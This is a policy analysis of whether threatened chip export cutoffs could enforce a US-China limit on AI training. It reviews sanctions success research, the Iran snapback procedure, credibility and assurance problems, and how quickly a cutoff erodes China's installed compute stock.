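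This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases researchers see differ systematically from those they don't. Drezner (2003) points out in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that fully informed governments should never impose sanctions. A sender that knew its threat would fail would gain nothing by making it, except perhaps a reputation for carrying out threats.

Real senders know less. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, describe a model in which the sender cannot tell whether a target that holds out is determined or only bluffing. In a simplified version, let *V* be what the sender gains if the target gives in, *K* what it costs the sender to impose the cutoff, and *b* the share of targets holding out that are bluffing and would give in once the cutoff began. Imposing it pays on average only if

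*bV* > *K*, or *b* > *K*/*V*.

If fewer targets than this bluffed, the sender would always back down, and more targets would try it. If more did, the sender would always impose the cutoff, and bluffing would stop paying. The share therefore settles at *K*/*V*. Suppose that this is one-fifth. Then 10 of the 60 weaker targets bluff, which makes them a fifth of the 50 that hold out. If the sender imposes half of its threatened cutoffs, the results look like this:

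| | Both sides fully informed | Some targets bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in at the threat | 60 | 50 |
| Sender backs down | 0 | 25 |
| Sender imposes the cutoff | 40 | 25 |
| Target gives in after the cutoff | 0 | 5 |
| Success rate of imposed cutoffs | 0% | 20% |
| Success rate of all threats | 60% | 55% |

Even with bluffing, a study of imposed cutoffs would find 5 of the 55 successes.

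### The dispute over imposed sanctions

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott made the best-known count of sanctions. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, they found 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about a third. Drezner notes that the success rate they found for sanctions imposed after 1973 was only 24%.

The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted five. He argued that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the others, that the target had never made the demanded concession in eight, and that six were trade disputes. His recount brings the success rate below 5%. Elliott disputed the recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. His objection about force matters for chips because a success that needed military pressure is a poor precedent for a penalty between two nuclear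 powers.

Both counts leave out nearly all successful threats. Drezner found that only five of the 116 cases in the Hufbauer data ended at the threat stage, before sanctions were imposed, and Hufbauer and his colleagues had coded four of those as complete successes. The third edition of their book, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, 2007), bases its statistics on 174 cases.

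### Counting the threats

Drezner looked for threats where governments make them openly, using three data sets on American attempts to make other countries lower trade barriers, respect labour standards or protect the environment. Many of these disputes ended before the United States imposed anything, and the targets made significantly larger concessions in those cases than when it imposed sanctions. For Russian economic coercion in the 1990s, the Institute for International Economics had recorded five cases of imposed sanctions, 40% of them successful. Drezner's own count, which included threats, had 39 cases, 59% of them successful.

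A larger source is the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset, compiled from news archives. It covers disputes in which a government restricted economic relations, or threatened to, and demanded a change of policy. The first version had 888 cases from 1971 to 2000. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) extended it to 1,412 cases. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 of these and only threatened to in 567.

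The success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. The target gave in at least partly in 384 cases, which is 27% of all cases and 37.5% of the 1,024 with a known outcome. If negotiated settlements also count, there were 576 successes, or 41% of all cases and 56% of those with a known outcome.

The results can also be divided by stage:

| Definition of success | Target gave in or settled at the threat | Target gave in or settled after sanctions |
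|---|---|---|
| Narrow: the target gave in at least partly | 134 of 625 threats (21%) | 93 of 285 impositions (33%) |
| Broad: negotiated settlements also count | 262 of about 1,053 threats (25%) | 314 of 845 impositions (37%) |

The narrow figures come from Morgan and Kobayashi, who followed only cases that began with a recorded threat and had the necessary data. The broad figures use every case in the dataset and count unknown outcomes as failures.

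Unenforced threats may explain why imposed sanctions succeeded more often than threats in these figures, which seems to contradict the theory. Senders did not follow through on 206 of the 491 failed threats in Morgan and Kobayashi's sample. A target that has seen senders fail to carry out their threats has good reason to wait, even if it would give in to a real cutoff.

The selection effect is still present in that sample. Of the 227 successes, 134 came at the threat stage, and a study of imposed sanctions would have missed them all. But including threats raises the success rate only slightly, from 33% of imposed sanctions to 36% of all threats, because the larger count also includes threats that senders abandoned. The older studies may therefore not have been far wrong about the success rate, even though they missed most of the successes.

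### What makes a threat more likely to work

Earlier studies disagreed about why some sanctions succeed, partly because they included different factors in their statistics. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) ran a regression with every possible combination of 18 proposed factors, 262,143 in all. They used 842 cases from the first version of TIES and counted negotiated settlements as successes.

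Targets were consistently more likely to give in, both to threats and to imposed sanctions, when they faced major or severe economic costs or when the sender acted through an international institution. Offers of rewards also seemed to make threats more effective, although that result depended more on which other factors the researchers included in the analysis. Threats to restrict exports did somewhat worse than other threats, which is discouraging for using chip supply this way.

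A coalition also seems to help. Among TIES cases with known outcomes, Morgan and colleagues found that targets gave in to 51% of multilateral efforts and 31% of unilateral ones. This may be partly because it is easier to form a coalition behind a demand that most countries already accept.

Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, tested three explanations of why threats work:

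- **Coercion.** The target gives in because sanctions would be expensive.
- **Information.** The target knows the sender well enough to tell whether it is serious.
- **Public commitment.** The sender's leaders would suffer at home if they backed down.

They used news coverage of each threat to rate expected costs as minor, major or severe. They measured information by counting how many alliances separated the two countries in the world's network of alliances. They measured public commitment by the sender's democracy score, assuming that voters punish leaders who make empty threats.

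Only expected cost clearly predicted whether a threat succeeded. Each step up the cost scale multiplied the odds of success by 5.9. A threat with a 30% chance of success at minor cost, for example, would have a 72% chance at major cost. Closer alliances and a more democratic sender didn't predict success on their own, but they did make threats more effective relative to imposed sanctions.

The result for cost is limited because the main test left out every target that held out until the sender imposed sanctions. The test covered 280 disputes that ended at the threat stage, and it compared those in which the target gave in or settled to those in which the sender gave up. The odds therefore don't show how likely a target is to give in when the sender is determined to carry out its threat.

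### Why imposed sanctions might fail for another reason

Morgan and Kobayashi tested the bargaining theory more directly. If targets consider how likely the sender is to follow through, making a cutoff more expensive for the sender should have surprising effects. Suppose *K*/*V* in the example above rises from one-fifth to one-third. The number of bluffers among the 60 weaker targets then rises from 10 to 20. Fewer threats succeed, but a larger share of imposed cutoffs do, because more of the targets holding out are bluffing.

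The data did not show this pattern. Threats that would be expensive for the sender seemed to fail more often, but the effect became uncertain once the researchers allowed for trade, alliances and other factors. Imposed sanctions succeeded no more often when they were expensive for the sender. Senders were also more likely to impose sanctions that would hurt the target badly, whereas the model predicts they would be less likely to, because a target that holds out against so much harm is probably determined.

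Morgan and Kobayashi suggest that researchers have misunderstood the costs of sanctions. Governments impose rules on the companies that trade, and those companies find new customers, new suppliers or ways round the rules. Much of the damage may therefore be a one-time cost of adjusting rather than a loss that continues until the sender lifts the sanctions.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the target gains 3 by defying the sender and loses 5 by adjusting to a cutoff. Before the cutoff, the target does better to give in, because defiance would leave it with a net loss of 2. Once it has adjusted, giving in would not recover the 5 and would forfeit the 3, so it holds out. The target may still resist the threat if it doubts that the sender can enforce a cutoff, and a country whose dealers have smuggled chips for years has reason to doubt it.

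This explanation also implies that threatening a cutoff is more useful than imposing one. But it gives the sender less reason to expect that an imposed cutoff would later win back the target's cooperation. If Chinese companies had already moved their work to Huawei's chips, a promise to restore the supply of Nvidia's might no longer be enough to bring Beijing back to an agreement.

### How far to trust the counts

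Hufbauer wrote in an essay for Cato Unbound that success is "in the eye of the beholder". A negotiated settlement usually includes concessions by the sender, so counting it as a full success overstates what the sanctions achieved. TIES coders also rated each side's outcome on a ten-point scale. They often disagreed about the scores but mostly agreed about which side had done better. By that measure, the sender did better in 44% of the cases with known outcomes.

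Private threats are harder to account for, particularly over security. Drezner explains that threats may stay private because the target does not want to be seen giving in, while the sender may want to protect an ally from embarrassment or hide its own retreat. TIES contains no earlier threat for about 360 of the 845 imposed sanctions, and Morgan and Kobayashi suspect that private threats preceded many of them. A private threat that leads to sanctions can still enter the data as an imposition, but one that succeeds or that the sender drops may leave no public trace. The true success rate could therefore be higher or lower than the recorded rate.

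Senders also choose what to demand. Nearly half of the TIES cases are purely about trade. Of the 186 cases between 2000 and 2005 that were not purely about trade, 71 arose from American demands that individual countries exempt Americans from prosecution by the International Criminal Court. A sender that won 56 of 80 easy demands and two of 20 hard ones would have an overall success rate of 58%, which would greatly overstate its chance of winning the next hard demand.

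Drezner replies that trade and environmental demands are not trivial, since they often require a country to change its own laws. He adds that most of the security and political cases in the Hufbauer data also involved modest demands. This makes the trade cases more useful for understanding how threats work, but a cap on AI training would still be a much larger demand than most in either set of cases.

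### How well the findings fit a chip cutoff

In Morgan and Kobayashi's basic model, a threat that would cost the sender little has an estimated 11% chance of success in security disputes and 23% in others. They counted a dispute as a security matter if the sender wanted to prevent military action, settle a territorial conflict or stop the target from supplying weapons. Bapat and colleagues report the opposite, that threats work better when the issue is important, but they used only the first version of TIES, which starts in 1971, and a broader category of important issues that included human rights. For an AI limit between military rivals, 11% seems the more sensible starting point, before allowing for anything particular to chips.

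Rivalry might further lower the chance that sanctions succeed. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, Drezner (1998) argues that governments which expect more conflict are quicker to use sanctions but less willing to give in to them, because conceding now could weaken them in the next dispute. This describes Washington and Beijing well. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker because Bapat and colleagues found no consistent effect of rivalry.

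The finding about severe costs is also hard to apply to a chip cutoff, because the TIES coders judged damage to the target's whole economy. In the middle estimate given earlier, closing remote access would remove 27% of China's compute, which would be a severe loss for its AI developers but a small one for an economy of China's size. Beijing would give in only if it valued that compute more than whatever it gained by breaking the limit. A chip cutoff has the unusual advantage that it can also reduce that gain, because a government that breaks a cap on training needs chips to exploit the violation. Losing soybean imports, by contrast, would not slow the forbidden project.

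Other conditions are more favourable. The controls already depend on several governments, and an agreement could give an international institution the job of finding violations. It could also state exactly which training runs were forbidden. Morgan and Kobayashi found that threats with a clear demand succeeded more often. An article summarised by Tufts University similarly attributes the lack of any visible concession in two cases to unclear and changing demands, even though the sanctions did crippling damage.

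The datasets also leave out much of the deterrence that a cutoff clause is meant to provide. Most TIES cases involve a demand that the target stop something it is already doing, whereas a clause in an AI agreement would threaten a penalty for a future violation. American law contains many such standing threats, including sanctions on countries that sponsor terrorism, but Morgan and colleagues include a country only once it breaks the rule. They reasonably feared that counting every country that never sponsored terrorism would exaggerate how well the threats worked. As a result, a clause that deterred every violation would never enter their data, and the 11% may be too pessimistic for an agreement that both countries had chosen to join.

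Washington imposed most of its chip controls since 2022 to slow China down and did not offer to lift them in return for a particular change of conduct. China's failure to make concessions is therefore weak evidence about what it would do if Washington made such an offer. TIES excludes restrictions that come without a demand.

### The closest cases

The Soviet gas pipeline dispute is the closest precedent for chip controls in its parties and methods, since one superpower tried to withhold a technology from another over a security matter. After Poland imposed martial law in December 1981, the United States stopped exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to western Europe. In June 1982 it extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology, much as it now does with chips. European governments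 told their companies to ignore the ban. The United States lifted it that November, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline. The ban failed partly because American allies made the equipment and would not cooperate.

In 1975 the United States pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant that could have separated plutonium for weapons, and threatened to withhold support for its civilian nuclear reactors. South Korea gave up the plant. This is one of the five threat-stage cases that Drezner found in the Hufbauer data. The bargain resembles trading chips for AI limits, since South Korea kept its access to a civilian technology by giving up a dangerous use of it. But unlike China, South Korea also relied on the United States for its defence.

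The United States has also made a broad threat against China. In 1993 President Clinton made the renewal of China's normal trade terms conditional on progress in human rights. China conceded little, and a year later he renewed the terms and dropped the condition. American companies stood to lose a great deal if he carried out the threat, as Nvidia and the cloud providers would from a chip cutoff.

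In 2025, Washington lifted restrictions on chip design software in exchange for rare-earth exports. That deal involved the same two countries and the same supply chain. China can therefore make concessions when the United States cuts off part of its chip supply. But China was also withholding rare earths that American factories needed, and it conceded only what Washington thought it had already secured.

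## Making a threatened cutoff believable

A threat to cut off a country's chips can deter that country from breaking an agreement only if it believes the government making the threat would follow through. The country must also believe that it will keep its supply if it complies. Creating both beliefs is hard because a government that seems eager to impose a cutoff may also seem likely to impose one without cause.

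### When a threat works

Let *G* be what the target gains by breaking the limit, *C* what it would lose in a cutoff, and *p* the probability that a violation leads to a cutoff. The target does better to comply if

*pC* > *G*.

If the gain is 40 and the loss is 100 (invented figures), the probability has to be above 40%.

The sender will impose the cutoff only if punishing the violation is worth more to it than the losses it would suffer, and the target will try to judge in advance whether that is the case. Suppose that inspectors would catch a violation 70% of the time, and that the target thinks Washington would then act half the time. The probability of a cutoff is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%. In this example, that is too low to deter the target, even though a cutoff would hurt it far more than the violation helps it. If the target thought Washington would act 60% of the time, the probability would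 be 42% and it would comply.

### What could hold Washington back

The United States has an unusual reason to carry out a threat to cut off chips. Most sanctions hurt the country imposing them and gain it little if the target holds out, but a chip cutoff would also slow a rival's AI development, which many American officials want anyway. Several obstacles could still stop them from imposing one.

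Lost sales matter little while chips are scarce, but they would matter more if supply caught up with demand, or if cloud companies had built data centres for Chinese customers and had to replace those customers. Share prices may worry a president more than lost sales do. When the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive broke in November 2026, major technology companies lost nearly $1 trillion in market value in one day of trading. The Los Angeles Times reports that Trump had avoided confronting Xi over AI partly because he did not want to endanger the technology boom.

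China could also retaliate, as it did with rare earths in 2025, and analysts told CNA in November 2026 that Beijing was prepared to answer further restrictions with its own. Mertens, in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, argues that targets are more likely to retaliate when they are stronger than the sender. He adds that controlling a chokepoint can give a country more power over a particular opponent than its economic size suggests. China's control of gallium and rare earths gives it this kind of power.

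American agencies may disagree about whether to impose a cutoff. BIS would have to stop the licences, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who oversees it, wanted looser chip rules than Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio or Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Before the November rule came out, Bessent said on television that Commerce "has the pen" to act. When reporters asked Trump about the dispute, he replied, "You can't say either is wrong or right." A target watching this could reasonably expect a cutoff to come late or not at all.

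A government that orders a cutoff depends on companies to carry it out. *When are Sanctions Effective?* (Bapat and Kwon, 2015) treats enforcement as part of the bargaining. If evasion let the target avoid half of its loss in the example above, *C* would fall from 100 to 50, and the probability of a cutoff would have to exceed 80%. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) relays a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a Californian server maker that exported more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia in less than two years. The computers served Chinese customers there, including ByteDance and Alibaba. Washington had blacklisted Aivres's Chinese parent, Inspur, in 2023, but not Aivres itself.

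Evidence of a violation may be ambiguous. A jump in a data centre's power use could come from a forbidden training run or from a surge in customer demand. Officials who cut off supply and turn out to be wrong will take the blame for wrecking the agreement, but they can always justify waiting for one more inspection.

A cutoff could also end the agreement even if the officials are right, because a target with no supply left to lose may turn the inspectors away. A sender that values the inspections may tolerate small violations to keep them, and the target may take advantage of this.

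### Allied suppliers and the Soviet pipeline

The United States could not stop the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982 because European governments told their companies to ignore the American ban. The governments objected partly because the ban interrupted contracts the companies had already signed, and partly because the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union.

In 1982, France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver compressors it had made for the Soviet gas pipeline, despite an American ban. Britain used a law against foreign interference in its trade to forbid several companies from obeying the ban. The United States then barred Dresser France and other European firms from receiving American oil and gas technology, so sanctions meant for the Soviet Union were now also hitting companies in allied countries. When Reagan lifted the ban that November,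 he announced an understanding with the allies about future trade with the Soviet bloc, but France said the same day that it was not a party to it.

Washington has more leverage over its allies' companies today because TSMC and ASML depend on American technology. But allies could raise the old objections again. Their companies would have signed contracts under an agreement that encouraged them to supply China, and their governments would notice if Washington exempted American exporters.

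The allies should commit to the cutoff before they ship the first chips. Each supplier government could promise to suspend its licences when a named body finds a violation, and companies could write that condition into their contracts. The governments could also agree to share the losses, for example by buying some of the withheld goods. Earlier research cited by Mertens supports doing this through an international organisation, because repeated dealings there make it easier for governments to hold a coalition together. His own results suggest that an organisation's backing also makes retaliation less likely.

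A later government can break such promises, and South Korea or Taiwan might fear Chinese retaliation more when the cutoff is due than when it signed. Getting an organisation's support also takes time and usually requires compromise. Mertens says this is why organisations take part in only about a quarter of sanctions.

### Why the target must expect to be spared

A threat gives the target no reason to comply if it expects the penalty either way. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a coercer needs a believable promise of restraint as well as a believable threat. Such a promise is an assurance. Let *a* be the probability that the target loses its supply even though it complies. It then does better to comply only if

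(*p* − *a*)*C* > *G*.

Suppose, as before, that the target gains 40 from a violation and loses 100 from a cutoff, but now believes it has a 25% chance of being cut off even if it complies. To deter a violation, the probability of a cutoff after one must now be above 65%, up from 40%.

Strengthening a threat can weaken the assurance that compliance will avert punishment. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this the assurance dilemma and illustrates it with the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his later book, explains that the steps coercers take to make threats more severe and believable also undermine the promise to withhold punishment. If Washington closed loopholes in its chip controls, got its allies to match them and gave BIS wider powers, Beijing would have less doubt that Washington could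 cut off its supply, but also more reason to fear a cutoff over an unrelated dispute.

*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* presents a model of disputes that could lead to war, in which threats are widely useful but assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. A chip agreement probably needs an assurance, because many American officials want to hold China back no matter what it does, and American chip policy has changed several times for reasons unrelated to Chinese conduct.

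Trump has offered mostly personal assurances. In Shenzhen he told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but NDTV notes that Trump has only two years left in office. An agreement could give Beijing a more durable assurance by releasing China from its limit if Washington stopped supply for any reason not listed in the text. Washington would then lose something by breaking its word. Delivering chips on time during unrelated disputes would also help, because Cebul and colleagues find that assurances depend on a reputation for restraint.

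### Smaller penalties and licences that lapse

If the only penalty is a complete cutoff, the sender will hesitate to use it against a minor violation. Graduated penalties give it something smaller to impose. The figures in this example are invented:

| Violation | Penalty | Gain to target | Loss to target | Loss to sender | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing records | Next shipment a month late | 2 | 5 | 1 | 40% |
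| Refused inspection | No new deliveries | 15 | 30 | 8 | 50% |
| Forbidden training run | No deliveries or remote access | 40 | 100 | 25 | 40% |

A sender that would lose 25 by punishing missing records would probably let them go. If it would lose only 1, it can punish them every time, and the target has less reason to treat the penalty as the end of the agreement. A small penalty must still outweigh what the target gains from the violation. A target could also commit many small violations that together hide a forbidden training run, so repeated violations should bring the next heavier penalty.

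Expiry dates, like the one on G42's access to chips, also make a threatened cutoff more believable when agencies disagree. If a licence lapses every quarter, a dispute between Commerce and the Treasury stops the supply of chips, which would continue under a licence with no end date. But expiry dates also make the assurance of continued supply less believable, because an official who opposes the agreement can end supply by delaying a signature. Renewing the licence automatically after a successful inspection would prevent this.

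An international body could decide whether a violation has occurred. Allies would give its finding more weight than an American accusation, and it would protect the target from a fabricated charge. But a government can stop such a body from working by keeping its seats empty. The United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body since 2019, as Mertens notes, and Russia and China have done something similar to the UN experts who were meant to monitor sanctions on Iran. The rules could keep members in office until they are replaced. Even then, the body would need evidence it could examine openly, which intelligence services may refuse to provide.

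### How snapback worked in the Iran deal

A snapback rule restores penalties automatically unless the parties agree to prevent it. The best-known example is in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the powers lifted sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to do so.

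The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), which includes the text of the deal, solves this by reversing the question. The procedure has these steps:

1. A participant complains to a joint commission of the parties, which has 15 days to settle the matter.
2. The foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board, or both at once, have another 15 days. The board's opinion is not binding.
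3. The commission considers any opinion from the board for up to five days.
4. If the participant is still dissatisfied, it notifies the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
5. The Council votes within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
6. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return after the thirtieth day.

A veto in the fifth step therefore restores the sanctions. The process takes about 65 days unless the parties agree to extend the earlier steps. In 2015, the Carnegie Endowment thought that these consultations gave Iran due process. However, nobody has to prove a violation. A participant only has to notify the Council of what it believes to be one, as Britain's representative told the Council in 2025.

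Iran stated in the deal that it would treat the return of any sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so using snapback risked ending the limits it was supposed to protect. The resolution also exempted lawful contracts that companies had already signed with Iran. A similar exemption in a chip agreement would let the target place enormous orders just before cheating, so the exemption should cover only payments for chips already delivered.

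### What happened when governments used it

The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran therefore lost much of the promised benefit while complying, and began exceeding the limits the next year. On 20 August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback anyway (Just Security, 2020), claiming in a letter that leaving the deal had not affected its right to do so (United Nations, 2020). Most Security Council members disagreed, and the sanctions did not return.

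Britain, France and Germany were slow to use their own right to use snapback. Iran Watch's timeline shows that they began the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020 and extended the talks indefinitely three weeks later. They notified the UN Security Council only on 28 August 2025, according to *Iran* (2025), a statement by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). That right would have expired on 18 October, so the approaching deadline may have forced the decision.

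The three countries offered to postpone snapback if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and addressed its stock of highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* quotes their complaint that Iran did not engage seriously, while Iran's foreign minister insisted that Iran had made good proposals. On 19 September, four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to continue sanctions relief and nine voted against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

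Snapback overcame the Russian and Chinese vetoes, but it could not make Russia and China enforce the restored sanctions. Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Both countries maintain that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025. A year later, the committee meant to oversee them had no chair and could not work. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China also vetoed an extension of the expert panel's mandate, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* reports that the Council had never approved any of the panel's members.

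The sanctions did not bring Iran back into compliance either. It moved to suspend an inspections agreement it had signed that same month, and in September 2026 the IAEA's board referred it to the Security Council for non-compliance (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). But snapback is not the only explanation, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors had been unable to verify its enriched uranium since then.

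### Adapting snapback to chips

Snapback could be easier to enforce for chips than for UN sanctions on Iran, which need the cooperation of every country that might trade with Iran, including Russia and China. A chip cutoff depends mainly on the few governments that control the supply chain, and they could stop new sales even if Beijing called the decision illegal.

The voting rule would need to change, however. If supply continued only when the Security Council voted for it, the United States could end it at any time with a veto, and China would have little assurance. China could likewise veto an ordinary resolution to punish it. A better rule might be to stop supply after the inspection body reports a violation, unless most supplier governments vote within 30 days to continue. Neither Washington nor Beijing could then decide alone. Beijing might still object that most suppliers are American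 allies, which is another reason to release China from the limit if they cut off its supply without a finding of violation.

### Automatic penalties and false alarms

An automatic penalty prevents the sender from losing its nerve, but it also takes away the chance to stop a mistake. Suppose that each quarterly inspection has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a violation (an invented figure). Over five years there would be 20 inspections, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be

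1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

A country that complied perfectly would still be more likely than not to lose its supply at some point, so the automatic rule would ruin the assurance. If the penalty required a second, independent check with the same error rate, the chance of a mistaken cutoff over five years would fall to about 5%. But some violators would escape. If each check caught 90% of real violations, the two together would catch 81%, which is still about twice the 40% needed in the first example, as long as the penalty follows.

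The checks must be independent, because two teams that read the same faulty power meter will make the same mistake. A second check also takes time, which matters if a forbidden training run lasts only a few weeks.

The sender can reduce the damage from a false alarm by making only the first penalty automatic. An alarm could immediately delay the next shipment, while the supplier governments would decide whether to end deliveries or close cloud accounts after a second check. If the alarm proved false, the target would still get its chips, but late. The agreement could also require the suppliers to add extra chips to a wrongly delayed shipment, which would compensate the target and give the suppliers a reason to examine the evidence quickly.

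## How long a cutoff takes to have an effect

A chip cutoff works slowly because it stops new deliveries but leaves the delivered chips running. A target may fully believe the threat of a cutoff and still break the agreement if it expects to get what it wants before the cutoff hurts. How much the cutoff hurts, and when, depends on the target's installed stock of working accelerators.

### A model of the installed stock

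A country's stock of compute changes from year to year as follows:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − retirement rate) + domestic output + imports.

The retirement rate is the share of accelerators that owners stop using each year because the chips break or are no longer worth running. Suppose a country starts with 100 units of compute and each year retires 10%, makes 20 units and imports 60 (the numbers are invented).

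| Years from now | Stock if imports continue | Stock after a cutoff | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 110 | 65% |
| 2 | 233 | 119 | 51% |
| 3 | 290 | 127 | 44% |

After three years, the country has less than half of what it would have had without the cutoff, but 27% more than on the day the cutoff began, so it can continue everything it was already doing.

After a cutoff, the stock shrinks only if the country retires more chips than it makes. If it made 5 units a year instead of 20, its stock would fall, but it would still have 86 units after three years. A cutoff therefore cannot quickly shut down an AI programme, even in a country that makes almost no chips.

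### How long accelerators last

The best public figures on chip failures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. Epoch AI counts 268 failures related to the chips in 54 days, a rate of about 11% a year. A report in SpaceDaily puts the rate in a Meta study of Llama at 9%, perhaps because it counts fewer kinds of fault. Owners can often restart or repair a chip that fails, so neither figure is a retirement rate.

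Chips in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, lasted fairly well when properly cooled. According to Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, more than 95% of those in the coolest part of the machine survived for three years. After six years, between 60% and more than 90% still worked, depending on their position, which implies that 2% to 8% failed each year.

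Some estimates are much shorter. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives a useful life of one to three years, citing an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traces the remark to an anonymous investor's social media post, which apparently quoted a paid interview, so the evidence is weak. Cloud companies have kept chips for much longer. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* notes that Microsoft's Azure retired several older Nvidia models seven to nine years after launch.

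Owners also retire working chips. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with a limited power supply can earn more by replacing old chips with new ones that do more work per watt. But an owner who cannot buy the new chips has no reason to scrap the old ones. Retirement rates in American data centres therefore probably overstate how fast a country's stock would shrink after a cutoff.

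Breakdowns would still cause some disruption. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) uses two and a half years of error data from Delta, another American supercomputer, to project that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity. A country that could no longer buy replacements would have to take those spares from its own stock.

### The model with Chinese figures

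ChinaTalk's count implies that about 1.8 million H100-equivalents were in China in early 2026, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 during the year. Suppose an agreement supplies another 400,000 H200s a year and Huawei's output stays constant. The next table gives China's stock after three years, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Retired each year | Basis for the rate | With continued supply | After a cutoff | Share left |
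|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Titan's best-placed chips | 5.5 | 4.3 | 79% |
| 10% | Meta's failures, if owners scrapped every failed chip | 4.8 | 3.7 | 77% |
| 20% | Five-year life, Epoch AI's default assumption | 4.1 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 33% | Three-year life | 3.2 | 2.4 | 74% |

Chip lifespans are disputed, but they barely affect the share of China's stock left after a cutoff, because shorter lives reduce the stock with or without one. In every row, China ends up with more compute than it has today. Its stock would shrink from the start only if owners retired more than 48% of it a year, which would mean an average chip lasted about two years.

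The size of the supply matters much more. If the sender had been delivering 1.5 million H200s a year, then three years after a cutoff China would have 48% of the computing power it would have had with continued deliveries, assuming a 10% retirement rate. The loss is also larger if chips are getting faster. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that performance has improved by 36% a year. If each year's 400,000 chips were 36% faster than the last, China would be left with 70% instead of 77%. Growth in Huawei's output would make the loss smaller.

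### Buying ahead

A target that expects a cutoff can delay the effects by stockpiling. In the invented example, if the country buys next year's 60 units early, it starts with 160 and postpones most of the first year's loss. In the three years after the cutoff it has 164, 168 and 171 units, or 96%, 72% and 59% of what it would have had with continued imports.

Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory delayed the effect of American controls by one to two years. The stockpile was still supplying chip production in 2026, more than a year after the controls closed the market.

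China may also have a reserve of finished chips. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would replace a year and a half of deliveries at 400,000 a year. If Chinese buyers already own them, Beijing could let them in the day after Washington ended supply.

Belfield's argument that advanced chips are hard to stockpile is only partly right. A stored chip sits unused while faster ones come out, so a large reserve is expensive. But at Rahman's rate of improvement, new chips would be only 36% faster after a year, so a government preparing to break an agreement might think the reserve well worth having. The sender could make stockpiling harder by releasing each batch only after inspectors had seen the previous one installed and running.

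### How fast each kind of cutoff works

| What the sender stops | When the target first notices | When the loss becomes large |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | The same day | The same day |
| Finished chips | About three months after the last delivery | One to three years |
| Memory for Chinese-made chips | When the stockpile runs out | Soon afterwards |
| Spare parts and servicing | When machines break and stored parts run out | Depends on the stores |
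| New chipmaking machines | When they would have started production | Two years or more |

Cutting off remote access takes effect fastest because the operator can close an account in the middle of a training run. The customer keeps any copies of the half-trained model it has downloaded, but it needs other chips to finish training. Washington has already changed access to hosted AI models within weeks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes American licence requirements that restricted foreign use of two such models in June 2026. On 26 June Washington exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for the more specialised model, and international access to the other returned on 1 July.

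Sales of finished chips can also stop quickly. Washington halted H20 sales to China in April 2025, and Nvidia sold none there in its next full quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. But Epoch AI assumes that a chip is first used in a data centre about three months after it is sold. On that assumption, the target's compute would keep growing for about three months after a cutoff, as chips already sold came into use.

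A ban on new chipmaking machines affects only future growth in domestic output. Suppose it would have risen from 20 to 30 and then 45 units in the invented example, but a ban keeps it at 20. With no imports, the stock after one year is 110 either way. After two years it is 119 instead of 129, and after three it is 127 instead of 161.

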